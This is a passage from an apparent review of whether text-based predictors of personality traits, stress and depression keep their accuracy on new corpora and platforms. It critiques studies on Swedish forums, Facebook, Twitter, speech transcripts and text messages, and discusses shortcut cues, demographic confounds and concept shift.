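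Saeteros and his co-authors do not think the Essays models are relying on shortcuts. Interviewed for *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), they described the MBTI models as essentially "cheating" but called "sorority" and "fun" genuine signs of extraversion. They also noted that "hate" counted towards agreeableness in sentences such as one student's complaint about her parents having to pay for her, which a method that only counts words would have misclassified. However, they looked for such examples only among texts that the models had classified correctly. This selection makes the models' reasoning look more sensible than it was, because the models misclassified around four in ten texts.

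The disagreement over "sorority" points to a weakness in the corpus view, because a cue can reflect the trait and still fail on a new corpus. Joining a sorority is an outgoing thing to do, so the word may well carry information about extraversion among American students, though it would carry none among Swedish adults. A failed transfer therefore does not prove that the model learned only shortcuts.

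### The Swedish forum model

In *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text*, Akrami, Fernquist and colleagues (2019) report the worst failure on new texts. They had no Swedish corpus with Big Five labels, so they made one. They downloaded over 70 million texts from four sites: Familjeliv, a forum about family life; Flashback, a forum about almost anything; Avpixlat, a news site critical of immigration; and Nordfront, the site of a national socialist movement. Eighteen psychology students rated excerpts for one trait at a time, on a scale from −3 to 3. Each excerpt had two to five sentences and at most 160 words.

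This produced a large set of 39,370 texts, nearly all with a single rating. The team then collected more ratings for a random selection of the texts that a student had rated −3 or 3, reasoning that the writers of these texts had shown their personalities more clearly. The resulting small set had 2,774 texts with an average of 4.5 ratings each.

The team's best model used ULMFiT, a 2018 method for adapting a language model to a new task with few labels. They first trained it on Swedish Wikipedia, Flashback and Familjeliv, then fine-tuned it on the small set. Its average R² was 0.49 in cross-validation but −1.34 on 186 cover letters whose writers had filled in a personality questionnaire. On 68 psychology students' descriptions of themselves, about 450 words each on themes such as food or politics, it was −2.44. R² was below zero for every trait in both tests, and the team concluded that the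 model did no better than a random baseline outside its training domain.

The table below gives the results by trait, with stability as the reverse of neuroticism. The variance of the forum scores is the squared error from always predicting the average. The variance of the cover letter scores is the reported squared error divided by 1 − R².

| Trait | Variance of true scores, forum → letters | Mean squared error, forum → letters | R², forum | R², letters | R², self-descriptions |
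|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 3.85 → 0.65 | 1.72 → 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.36 | −2.75 |
| Extraversion | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.85 | 0.34 | −0.41 | −0.89 |
| Openness | 2.98 → 0.47 | 1.74 → 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −1.67 |
| Agreeableness | 2.33 → 0.26 | 0.57 → 1.44 | 0.75 | −4.56 | −5.72 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.08 → 0.52 | 1.84 → 0.88 | 0.39 | −0.70 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.61 → 0.50 | 1.28 → 0.97 | 0.49 | −1.34 | −2.44 |

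The starting figure of 0.49 is inflated because it comes from texts picked for their extreme ratings, which makes high and low scorers easier to tell apart. When the team trained and tested the same kind of model on the large set, whose texts the rating tool had picked at random, the average R² was −0.02. Noisy ratings explain part of this. On the large set, an agreement score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance ranged from 0.51 for agreeableness to −0.26 for stability. Many short forum posts also probably contain no hint of their writer's personality, as the team suspected.

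The meaning of the labels also changed between the tests. The labels for the forum texts were psychology students' impressions of a few sentences, while those for the cover letters and self-descriptions came from questionnaires the writers answered about themselves. Observers' ratings are easier to predict from text than self-reports, so performance would have dropped somewhat even if the writing had stayed the same. Cover letters make the mismatch worse because applicants want to sound conscientious and agreeable whatever they are like.

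R² also depends on the spread of the true scores, because it compares the squared error with their variance. Ratings of extreme forum posts cover most of the scale, while a questionnaire averages many answers and puts most people near the middle. For agreeableness, the variance fell about ninefold, from 2.33 on the forum to 0.26 on the questionnaire. The squared error rose from 0.57 to 1.44, but with the forum's variance, an error of 1.44 would still have given an R² of 0.38. For stability, openness and conscientiousness, the squared error fell by about half, and R² still turned negative.

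The model was much more accurate than giving everyone the average score on the forum texts, but clearly less accurate on the cover letters. Its average absolute error was similar on both, at 0.84 scale points on the forum texts and 0.80 on the cover letters. Giving everyone the average score would have led to an error of 1.37 on the forum texts but only about 0.56 on the cover letters, if the scores there follow a bell curve. The model's cover letter scores would therefore have badly misled anyone who used them without adjustment.

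Akrami and colleagues did not report correlations, so it is unknown whether the model could still rank people. The correlation is easiest to estimate for extraversion, because the variance of its true scores changed least. Suppose the predictions varied as much on the cover letters as they should have on the forum. If their average was exactly right, an R² of −0.41 implies a correlation of about 0.03, and the ranking would be useless. If the average was off by 0.4 points, the same R² implies a correlation of about 0.2, which is the lower end of what PANDORA models achieve in-domain. An error of that size is plausible for a model trained largely on comments from two far-right or anti-immigration sites and applied to job applicants.

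A study of shortcuts has to separate such effects. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, splits a collapse in accuracy into a part due to changed class proportions and a part due to a lost ability to tell the classes apart. For the Swedish model, correlations alone would have been quite informative, at least on the cover letters, where a test with 186 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. For the 68 self-descriptions, the correlation would have to be about 0.33 to give the same chance.

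The model may well have relied on recognising which site a text came from. Texts from Avpixlat and Nordfront, which supplied 53% of the small set, received more negative ratings, while those from Familjeliv and Flashback received more positive ones. The raters did not know the source of each text, but a model can easily learn to recognise arguments about immigration or questions about pregnancy. Doing so would have raised the in-domain R² without helping the model rate cover letters. Training on three of the sites and testing on the fourth would have shown how much of the 0.49 depended on recognising the site.

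The Swedish results are therefore compatible with the corpus view, but also with other explanations. They show that the predicted scores were wrong on new texts, but not whether the model had learned anything about personality.

### The same problem in mental health research

Researchers who try to detect mental illness from social media have investigated shortcuts in more detail. Depression and schizophrenia are conditions, not traits, and can come and go, but the models and the ways of collecting labels are very similar to those used for traits.

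*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) compared three substitutes for a clinical diagnosis in identifying Twitter users with schizophrenia. The first method counted all followers of a support organisation's account as patients, which gave 861 people. The second searched for statements such as "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia", which gave 412. In the third, two clinicians read such a statement and the 20 posts around it, and judged 153 of 635 cases genuine. The team trained a model on each group, with other Twitter users as controls, and tested all three on 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 55 controls.

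Each model did well on its own kind of data and poorly on the patients. The one based on followers did worst, probably because carers, clinicians and campaigners also follow such accounts. The one based on the clinicians' judgements did best, so a better label helped, but all three did significantly worse than a model trained on the patients' own data.

The choice of controls can accidentally introduce a shortcut into a corpus. The team removed anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia from the Twitter control group to avoid including patients. But everyone in the group with self-reported diagnoses had mentioned it by definition, so the word separates the two groups almost perfectly unless researchers delete it. The depression corpus eRisk2017 handles this problem more carefully. Its makers deleted the post in which each user disclosed a diagnosis and chose controls who were active in Reddit's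 depression forum without being depressed (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*). A model then cannot succeed just by noticing that someone talks about depression.

The loss on the schizophrenia patients could also have other causes. The patients had a median of 28,555 posts, against 320 for the followers of the support account, and their data came from Facebook, while the proxy groups' data came from Twitter. *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) tested models across platforms and found a substantial loss, as well as several confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate accuracy.

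Outdated labels may also explain part of the performance loss in depression detection. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers attach one self-disclosed diagnosis to everything a person wrote over a period that may be long or short, although depression changes over time. This is less of a problem for personality, since someone's extraversion is unlikely to change much over a few years of posts.

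The best evidence that shortcuts cause some of the loss comes from experiments that remove features. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, models restricted to the symptoms in a depression questionnaire transferred much better than a standard BERT model across three social media datasets. If discarding most of the text improves predictions on other datasets, the discarded text must have been making the standard model's predictions there worse.

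### Whether different corpora yield the same words

If predictors learned only their training corpora, a model trained on Reddit and one trained on Twitter should rely on unrelated sets of words. In *Personality Predictive Lexical Cues and Their Correlations*, He and de Melo (2021) deleted type names from the texts of eight MBTI datasets, trained several kinds of model on each dataset, and compared the models' word weights. They reported that the weights for the same MBTI pair correlated well across datasets and models.

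They then kept the words that appeared in at least 60% of their lists. Signs of extraversion included "bar", "wine", "haha" and "lol", and signs of introversion included "awkward" and "probably". Feeling types used "wonderful" and "adorable", and judging types used "career" and "husband". Many of these words are unsurprising and are not jargon from a particular forum. Others look like artifacts of the corpora. "Introvert" was one of the top signs of introversion, even though the type names had been removed, and "para", probably the Spanish word, was a sign of a sensing type.

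This is evidence against the pure form of the corpus view, but weaker than a comparison of eight datasets suggests. Three of the eight come from one Twitter collection and differ in how many tweets they include per person. Four come from one Reddit collection, and three of those are subsets of the fourth. There were therefore only three independent sources, and a word could pass the 60% threshold without appearing in the Kaggle lists at all. He and de Melo at first found only 27 common words for intuition or sensing, so they relaxed the thresholds until they had 85.

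Some of the models behind the lists may also have learned very little, including those for introversion and intuition, whose predictions He and de Melo considered fairly reliable because they had the highest accuracy. On Twitter, every version of their ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large weights) scored exactly 75% for intuition or sensing, whatever features it used. A rule that always picks the more common type would also get the same score whatever the features. On Reddit, most accuracies for introversion or extraversion were 77% or 78%, close to the 79% of introverts among PANDORA's MBTI users.

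Where the classes were more equal, the Kaggle set stood out again. Ridge regressions on single words classified feeling and thinking types with 81% to 83% accuracy on that set, compared with 67% to 71% on Reddit and 57% to 64% on Twitter. The type names had already been removed, so other traces of the forum's main subject probably helped, though the Kaggle set also has far more people than the Twitter sets.

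A comparison with Big Five research also gave mixed results. He and de Melo correlated their word weights with those in a list published by Schwartz and colleagues in 2013. Extravert words correlated with that list's extraversion words at 0.71, and feeling words with its agreeableness words at 0.84, consistent with how the two schemes relate in questionnaires. When He and de Melo instead used their own Big Five list, built from about 400 YouTube video transcripts, the correlations were −0.14 and 0.23, and neither was statistically significant. They attribute this to the small sample. The labels may also matter, because they recorded viewers' impressions of the speakers rather than the speakers' own answers.

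Words can also recur across corpora because they indicate something other than personality. The list for feeling or thinking, the pair least affected by masking in the Kaggle posts, correlated at 0.73 with a published list of words and phrases typical of women and men. The correlation was only 0.23 with a list of single words, and it was not significant with lists specific to one age group. A model that detected only women's writing would therefore keep some of its accuracy on any platform where women are more likely than men to be feeling types.

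## The view that a weaker but real signal carries over

If some words indicate the same trait on both Reddit and Twitter, as He and de Melo found, a predictor trained on one should keep part of its accuracy on the other. Novikov and colleagues conclude in their review that such predictors do "substantially worse outside their training domains but stay above a random baseline". The residual signal is the part of a predictor's accuracy on a new corpus that is above chance.

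Their conclusion rests on five studies, and most of them give it little support. In the Swedish forum study, R² was below zero for every trait on both sets of new texts. Carducci and colleagues reported only squared error, which doesn't show whether a predictor beat chance. Jaidka and colleagues predicted stress and empathy, not the Big Five. Siddique and Fung moved a predictor between languages using word vectors learned from parallel texts, and it did better than a single-language model on three of five traits, which isn't evidence of a weaker signal. Only the fifth study tested Big Five predictors on a second English corpus and reported a measure that readers can compare with chance.

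### Facebook posts and recorded interviews

*Lexical And Acoustic Deep Learning Model For Personality Recognition* (An and Levitan, 2018) used two very different corpora. One was the 250-user myPersonality sample, with 9,917 Facebook status updates. The other, CXD, came from a Columbia University project on deception and contained about 125 hours of English speech. Its 346 speakers, native speakers of American English or Mandarin, lied in some of their answers and told the truth in others. An and Levitan divided the transcribed speech into 29,175 turns, averaging about nine seconds each, and trained neural networks to label each turn or status update as high or low on every trait.

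Averaged over the five traits, the best networks trained and tested on the same corpus reached 67% accuracy on myPersonality (Facebook posts) and 61% on CXD (speech). Networks trained on the other corpus reached 60% on myPersonality and 53% on CXD. If the classes were equal in size, the correlation would fall from 0.51 to 0.31 on Facebook posts and from 0.34 to 0.09 on speech. On that assumption, a good part of the signal carries over from speech to Facebook posts, but very little carries over from Facebook posts to speech.

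The classes are not equal in size, however. The myPersonality labels supposedly come from a median split, but 176 of the 250 users are labeled high in openness, and they wrote 74% of the status updates. The table below compares the networks with two rules that ignore the text, using the class sizes An and Levitan give for each corpus.

| Tested on | Trained on the same corpus | Trained on the other corpus | Always the test corpus's commonest class | Always the training corpus's commonest class |
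|---|---|---|---|---|
| myPersonality | 67% | 60% | 60.3% | 50.7% |
| CXD | 61% | 53% | 52.7% | 51.1% |

*(The last column applies to the networks trained on the other corpus.)*

The networks trained and tested on the same corpus beat a rule that always predicts that corpus's most common answer by seven or eight points. The networks trained on the other corpus did no better than the rule, so by this standard the whole advantage disappeared.

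This standard may be too strict, because a network that was not trained on the new corpus has no information about which class is more common there. If it ignored the text and always gave the most common answer from its training corpus, it would be right only 51% of the time on either corpus. Compared with that, 60% accuracy looks like a real signal.

The averages don't show which comparison is fairer. A network may give nearly all unfamiliar texts the same answer, and that answer may happen to be the more common one. There are 32 possible combinations of one fixed answer for each of five traits, and only one gives 60% accuracy on myPersonality. Any single network is therefore unlikely to reach that combination by accident, but it is less unlikely that one will when researchers try several and report the best, as An and Levitan did. Results for each trait and class would show what happened,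 but An and Levitan published only the averages.

An and Levitan themselves concluded that the models "do not generalize well, but can still capture useful information across corpora". They were comparing the models with older methods trained on the test corpus itself, which had reached 61% on myPersonality and 50% on CXD. Those are weak baselines, since always giving the most common answer scores 60.3% and 52.7%. Novikov and colleagues' statement about a random baseline therefore relies partly on a comparison with weak models.

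The size of the fall is also uncertain. For speech, the in-domain networks could use 384 acoustic features, such as pitch and loudness, which a network trained on Facebook text could not have learned to use. Some of the drop from 61% to 53% may therefore come from losing those features. For Facebook, the starting figure may be too high. An and Levitan kept all of a speaker's turns together when they split the CXD data, but they don't mention doing the same with each user's status updates, so one user's posts may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

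### The same people on Facebook and Twitter

The people, the medium and the task all differ between Facebook posts and deceptive interviews. Comparing two platforms used by the same people removes the first difference. *Facebook versus Twitter* (Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar, 2018) found that models trained on Facebook posts predicted age, gender, stress and empathy more accurately than models trained on the same users' tweets. When the amount of training text was equal, the two sets of models were equally accurate. Facebook's advantage therefore came at least partly from people writing more there.

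According to Novikov and colleagues, the same study found that models trained on Twitter transferred to Facebook better than models trained on Facebook transferred to Twitter. However, reversing the direction also changes the texts the model is tested on. A Twitter-trained model tested on Facebook has more text for each person, which could make it look more transferable even if it had not learned more general cues.

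To separate these effects, researchers need a third result, from a model trained and tested on the target platform. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress Using Social Media* (Guntuku, Buffone and colleagues, 2019) provides one for stress. Its 601 American participants had each written more than 900 words on both Facebook and Twitter and had filled in the Perceived Stress Scale, ten questions about the previous month. The team fitted one set of regressions on LIWC word categories and another on topics (clusters of words that tend to occur together), then tested each model on held-out participants. The correlations with the questionnaire were as follows.

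| Features | Facebook to Facebook | Facebook to Twitter | Twitter to Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word categories | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Topics | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

On Twitter, the Facebook models' correlation with stress fell by about a fifth when they used word categories and by half when they used topics. Models trained on Twitter did hardly better there. For word categories, training on Facebook instead of Twitter made no measurable difference, and the whole drop came from tweets being weaker evidence of stress. For topics, it accounted for about 0.03 of the 0.16 drop. The topics came from Facebook status updates, which may be why they suited Twitter less well than the word categories, which came from a general dictionary.

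This is much better evidence that a signal carries over than the interview study, where a network trained on the target corpus clearly outperformed one trained elsewhere. The evidence is limited, though, because the people were the same on both platforms. Stress over the past month is also less stable than a Big Five trait, and stressed people may mention their stress directly.

### Facebook posts and text messages

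Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for private messages, with 120 American adults who shared their Facebook posts and installed an app that recorded what they typed on their phones. They used both new models based on RoBERTa vectors and word-based models that other researchers had trained on Facebook. The table shows how the models' predictions correlated with the participants' own answers. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each text-message correlation, calculated from the sample size.

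| Model | Facebook | Text messages | 95% interval, text messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, words | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.58 |
| Depression, words | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Life satisfaction, words | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.31 |
| Stress, words | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.00 to 0.35 |
| Depression, RoBERTa | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.26 |
| Life satisfaction, RoBERTa | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
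| Stress, RoBERTa | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.39 |

An eighth model predicted gender, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 80%. Women made up 69% of the participants, so the model's advantage over always answering "woman" fell by half, from 22 percentage points to 11.

Liu and colleagues found a significant drop only for age and gender and concluded that the differences between the platforms do not impede generalization. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Testing the same people on both platforms makes the comparison more precise, but how much depends on how closely each person's two scores agree, which the team did not report. If the Facebook and text-message scores for depression correlated at 0.5, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy, from a correlation of 0.36 to 0.29, would range from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.24, which is two-thirds of the original correlation.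 The study would have needed about 215 people for an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the correlation. The models predicted age and gender best, so a drop was easiest to detect for those two characteristics.

The results support the weaker claim that some signal carries over. All six correlations for depression, life satisfaction and stress stayed positive, with an average of 0.21 on text messages compared with 0.26 on Facebook. Three of the intervals lie entirely above zero. The six results come from the same 120 people, so they are not independent.

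Some of the loss probably reflects the amount of text. The median participant had written 12,800 words on Facebook but only 3,607 in text messages. A score based on less text contains more random noise, much like a score from a shorter questionnaire, and psychologists estimate the effect with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the shorter text = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of the score from the full text, and k is the fraction of the text that remains. The correlation with the trait shrinks in proportion to the square root of the reliability. If we assume the Facebook scores had a reliability of 0.8, then with k = 0.28 the reliability would fall to 0.53, and every correlation would shrink by 19%. The expected correlation for the word-based depression model would be 0.29, matching what Liu and colleagues found. For stress it would be 0.17, close to the observed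 0.18, and for age it would be 0.55, above the observed 0.45. On this assumption, a shortage of words could account for the whole drop in the depression and stress models, but only part of the drop in the age model.

Liu and colleagues looked for a different cause in word use. For each word, they multiplied its weight in the depression model by the difference in how often people used it on the two platforms. Contractions such as "i'm" and "haven't" stood out in text messages, and "family", "sick" and "anniversary" on Facebook. The sum of these products over all words is the difference between the average predicted scores on the two platforms. The products can therefore explain why a model might rate everyone as more depressed on one platform than on the other. They cannot explain why the correlation fell, because shifting everyone's score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged.

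The team also trained new models on the 120 participants' own texts, with odd results. A stress model trained on text messages correlated with the questionnaire at 0.38 when applied to Facebook, but at only 0.12 when applied to text messages. Even a model trained on Facebook reached only 0.24 on Facebook. The likely reason is that the tests differed. Within a platform, the researchers left out one person at a time and predicted that person's score. Across platforms, as they describe the procedure, they trained a model on one set of texts and applied it to other texts by the same people. The model could then partly match texts to individuals by their habits and reproduce scores from its training data. The higher cross-platform figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do with new people on another platform.

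### Tests on more corpora

A comparison of two platforms can't show how much accuracy a predictor typically loses. In *On the generalisability of personality models*, Blanchard and Daelemans (2024) set out to measure the typical loss by collecting published datasets with personality labels and testing every model on every dataset. They also built an open-source program for such tests. They announced the results in a conference abstract that contained no figures, and no full table seems to have appeared since.

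More recent work covers only parts of such a table. In *Large-Language-Models-as-a-Judge in Theory-Agnostic Adaptive Metric-Alignment...*, Tan, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained models on Essays or the Kaggle MBTI set and tested them on both. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of high scorers and the share of low scorers that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50% whatever the class sizes. Ordinary classifiers did much worse on the corpus they weren't trained on, whichever one that was.

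The team had more success with a prototypical network, which averages the vectors of a few labelled examples from each class and assigns a new text to the class with the closest average. After training on the Kaggle set, it did about as well on Essays as an ordinary classifier trained on Essays. Training it on Essays did not help on the Kaggle set. Tan and colleagues see this as a sign of the Kaggle data's quality.

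That success was modest. The team's best baseline model averaged 57% on Essays, so a model that matches an ordinary classifier there is at most seven points above chance. On the Kaggle set itself, the best baseline averaged 81%. A prototypical network also needs labelled examples, and these usually come from the target corpus, which would give it an advantage over a model that has seen no labels there.

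Differences between the two labelling schemes limit what any model could achieve in this test. Tan and colleagues match each MBTI pair to a Big Five trait, such as judging/perceiving to conscientiousness. Among PANDORA's users, the absolute correlation between these two was only 0.58. A model that predicted MBTI types perfectly would therefore still make many mistakes about conscientiousness, even on texts from its training corpus. The drop between Essays and the Kaggle set combines the effect of this mismatch with any effect of the change in texts.

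*Big Five Personality Prediction through Emotion-Conditioned Representations and Learnable Psycholinguistic Mapping* (Zangari, Schnyder and Picca, 2026) reports that adding information about emotions to a language model improved its average F1 score by at least 15% on texts from other domains. This shows that some methods transfer better than others, but how much signal survives depends on the starting score. For example, a 15% gain on an F1 of 0.40 gives only 0.46, which is below what random guessing achieves when two classes are equal in size.

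Combining corpora is another, indirect test, because adding data from a second corpus should help only if the two have something in common. *Ensemble Methods for Personality Recognition*, an early experiment, combined information from different genres and languages and reported better predictions. Tan and colleagues got worse predictions when they trained an ordinary classifier on Essays and the Kaggle set together, possibly because the two labelling schemes conflict.

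### The trait, or only age and gender

A correlation that persists on a new platform may reflect age and gender rather than the trait, because a model can still recognise them in the new text. In Liu and colleagues' study, ages estimated from text messages still correlated at 0.45 with actual age.

A simple calculation shows how large a correlation with a trait this could produce. If a text-based score is related to a trait only through age, then

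r(score, trait) = r(score, age) × r(age, trait)

In Guntuku and colleagues' sample, age, gender and race together predicted stress with a correlation of 0.25. If text messages reveal that combination as well as they reveal age alone (a correlation of 0.45), a purely demographic score would correlate with stress at about 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.11. Liu and colleagues' stress models reached 0.18 and 0.23, but with 120 people neither figure is clearly different from 0.11. Their word-based depression model reached 0.29. Age alone could produce that only if age and depression correlated at 0.64, which is implausibly high. This hints that the depression model detects more than age, although the lower end of its interval, 0.12, is no higher than age, gender and race together might give.

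Guntuku and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they also combined demographic information with language. Their combined models correlated with stress at 0.33 on Facebook and 0.26 on Twitter, compared with 0.25 for age, gender and race alone. These figures imply that among people with the same demographics, the correlation between language and stress (the partial correlation) is about 0.22 for Facebook and 0.07 for Twitter. The Twitter figure is below the roughly 0.08 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 601. The true contribution of language may be even smaller on both platforms, since the combined models appear to have used income and education as well.

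On Facebook, language added a good deal to what demographics revealed. The team's word counts fit this, since more stressed people used "I" more often (a correlation of 0.22) and "we" less often (−0.18), even after the team controlled for age and gender. On Twitter, demographics could explain nearly everything. In the successful transfer described above, the Facebook model's correlation of 0.23 on Twitter was slightly lower than that of age, gender and race alone. The combined result for Twitter came from models trained on tweets, so it does not show exactly how much of that 0.23 was demographic. Still, a correlation of this size after transfer does not prove that a model has detected the trait.

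The evidence is thinner for the Big Five. An and Levitan (2019), in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Differences to Improve State and Trait Recognition*, found that giving their networks demographic information improved personality recognition from speech. The information may predict the traits directly, or it may help a network interpret cues that differ between groups. The result doesn't show to what extent networks without demographic information had already inferred it from speech. None of the 220 papers that Novikov and colleagues reviewed measured how much a predicted trait adds to the information from other measures.

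PANDORA would suit such a test because Gjurković and colleagues collected demographic labels as well as Big Five scores. Researchers could train a predictor on another corpus, apply it to PANDORA's users and see whether adding the predictor's scores improves a prediction from age and gender. They would need about 780 users with all the labels to detect a partial correlation of 0.10.

The choice of training corpus can rule out part of the demographic explanation. The writers in Essays were students, most of them presumably close in age, so a model trained on their essays could learn little about how language changes over a lifetime. If its scores still correlated with extraversion among Reddit users of all ages, age would be an unlikely explanation. Gender could still explain the correlation, because a class of students usually includes both men and women.

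## The view that traits show differently in different settings and groups

A predictor can learn a real pattern in one corpus and still fail on another where the pattern doesn't hold, a problem called concept shift. Suppose anxious students write "I" more often than calm students, but anxious engineers on a work forum use it no more than their colleagues. A predictor that relies on "I" would work for the students and be useless on the forum. If concept shift is common, part of the fall in accuracy comes from differences in how people express themselves, and removing shortcut cues from the training corpus would not prevent that part.

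### The lens model

The psychological version of this idea is the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in the 1950s. Observers cannot see a trait directly, so they judge it from a combination of cues, such as a loud voice or frequent mentions of friends. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with the trait, and a weight, which is how much the observer relies on it. Judgements are accurate when the weights match the validities. A trait predictor is also an observer, and training fits its weights to the validities in one corpus.

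Some simple algebra shows what happens when the validities change. Suppose the cues are uncorrelated with each other and all have the same spread. Let v be a cue's validity in the training corpus and w its validity in the target corpus. A regression gives each cue a weight proportional to v, so its predictions correlate with the true scores in the target corpus at

r = Σvw / √(Σv²)

The table applies this to an invented predictor with three cues.

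| Corpus | Validities of the three cues | r, original model | r, model trained on this corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Target corpus where every cue is half as strong | 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Target corpus where the strongest cue reverses | −0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.41 |

Comparing the original model with a new one trained on the target corpus can show whether the cues there have weakened or reversed. If every cue is half as strong, the new model does no better than the original, because the texts contain less information about the trait. If the strongest cue reverses, the original model is useless, but the new one would work as well as the original did on its own corpus. However, the new model can also learn the target corpus's own shortcut cues, which would exaggerate its advantage. In a comparison of this kind for stress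 on Facebook and Twitter, the two models did equally well with word categories, so the cues on Twitter were probably weaker but related to stress in the same direction.

### Overfitting or changed expression

Yakut Kılıç and Pan, in *Cross-Domain Error Correction in Personality Prediction* (2016), disagree with this view, attributing such differences mainly to overfitting to the training domain rather than to a personality that changes with the situation. They compared predicted conscientiousness for users of Facebook, Quora and Twitter and found three very different distributions, although the Quora and Twitter users were the same people. A person's questionnaire score is the same whichever of their texts is used, so when two predictions for one person conflict, at least one must be wrong. In their view, an accurate predictor would return the questionnaire score whatever the text, and they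 propose rescaling the predictions to bring them closer to it.

Their premise is sound, but their conclusion does not follow because they consider only two explanations, a badly trained model and a changing personality. Personality could also stay the same while people show it differently. An outgoing person may joke with friends on Twitter and explain tax law on Quora. If the Quora answers contain no trace of extraversion, even a perfect model cannot recover the person's questionnaire score from them. The different distributions of predicted scores are also weak evidence about the cause. A model that rated everyone ten points lower on Quora would produce different distributions even if it ranked people in the same order on both sites.

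Researchers can compare the two accounts by using a cue chosen in advance, such as how often people write "I". A simple word count has no weights to overfit, so if overfitting is the main problem, the count's correlation with the questionnaire score should be about the same everywhere, apart from chance. If people express traits differently across settings or groups, the correlation should vary too and sometimes reverse, as the link between "you" and conscientiousness did between men and women in Mehl and colleagues' recordings.

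The accounts also differ on what more data would achieve. Training on many varied corpora should reduce overfitting. But if a cue indicates more of a trait in one setting and less of it in another, no single weight is right for both, and a model needs information about where a text comes from.

### The same people in two forums

People change their style between settings. In *ASIA*, Koschate, Naserian and colleagues (2021) compared posts from the parenting and feminism sections of Mumsnet, a British parenting site. For each of 461,371 posts of at least 25 words, they calculated 44 features of style, including pronouns, long words, emotion words and punctuation, but left out topic categories such as family and work. A logistic regression on these features distinguished posts from the two sections with an AUC of 0.92.

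They then applied the model to one random post from each section by each of the 2,333 users who had posted in both, and the AUC fell to 0.76. Part of the original difference therefore seems to come from who posts in each section, and the rest from people adapting their style. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 means that these users' average score differed by about one standard deviation between the sections.

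Trait predictors use some of the features that changed. Posts about feminism had more long words, negations, swear words and negative emotion words, while posts about parenting had more exclamation marks and positive emotion words. Negative emotion words usually count towards neuroticism, so a predictor could easily rate the same woman as more neurotic in the feminism section.

The two sections also differ in topic and audience, so Koschate and colleagues ran an experiment with 43 people who were both parents and feminists. They randomly assigned each person to list things that they and other parents do, or things that they and other feminists do. Everyone then wrote about healthy mealtimes, the objectification of women and climate change, knowing that only the researchers would read it. The Mumsnet model identified which list a writer had been assigned with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.71, depending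 on the topic. The confidence intervals are wide, with the lowest starting at 0.52. Topic and audience cannot explain the result, because they were the same for both groups. The model also reached an AUC of 0.71 on 263 Reddit users who had posted in both a parenting and a feminism forum.

These studies did not measure personality, so they show that a setting can change everyone's style but not that it changes how well style reveals a trait. For example, if all users in the feminism section used more negative words by the same amount, their ranking within that section would not change. The shift is a bigger problem in a corpus such as PANDORA, where people write in many different forums, because their predicted scores then depend partly on where they post.

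### The word "I" and depression

A predictor ranks people less well within one setting only if the correlation between cue and trait changes. The best-studied example is the link between depression and use of "I". Researchers have counted the same few pronouns in many settings, so this link is a good test of the overfitting account, even though depression is not a trait.

The link between symptoms and word use depends on what people are asked to write or talk about. In *Me, myself, and I*, patients with anorexia who had more symptoms of depression and anxiety used "I" more when recalling negative memories, but not when recalling positive ones. The same pattern appeared in people without depression, but not in two samples of depressed patients. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, found that students with symptoms used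 "I" more in a negative memory task and used more negative words in both negative and positive memory tasks. Negative words were therefore more consistently linked to symptoms across the tasks than "I" was. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports a similar difference between young adults' negative and positive stories about their own lives.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because a correlation can be significant in one task and not in another even when the two correlations hardly differ. To show that the link changes between tasks, researchers have to test whether the two correlations differ.

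In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited 868 Americans who shared their Facebook posts and filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were White, and the two groups were matched on age and gender. Use of "I" increased with depression severity among White participants but not among Black participants, a significant difference. Black participants also used "I" more overall than White participants. A predictor that adds points for each "I" would therefore tend to overestimate Black participants' depression, and the extra points would not help identify which of them were depressed.

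The team also trained models on each group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table shows the correlations between questionnaire scores and the predictions of models based on words, word categories and topics.

| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A model trained on Black participants' posts worked no better for Black participants than the model trained on White participants' posts. It should have worked better if the cues to depression were reversed or replaced by others in Black participants' posts. The result is consistent with the cues being weaker, although with only 434 people in each group, the model might have missed cues that exist. Race significantly altered the link to depression for five of the 23 negative-emotion topics related to it, including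 topics about self-criticism and worthlessness.

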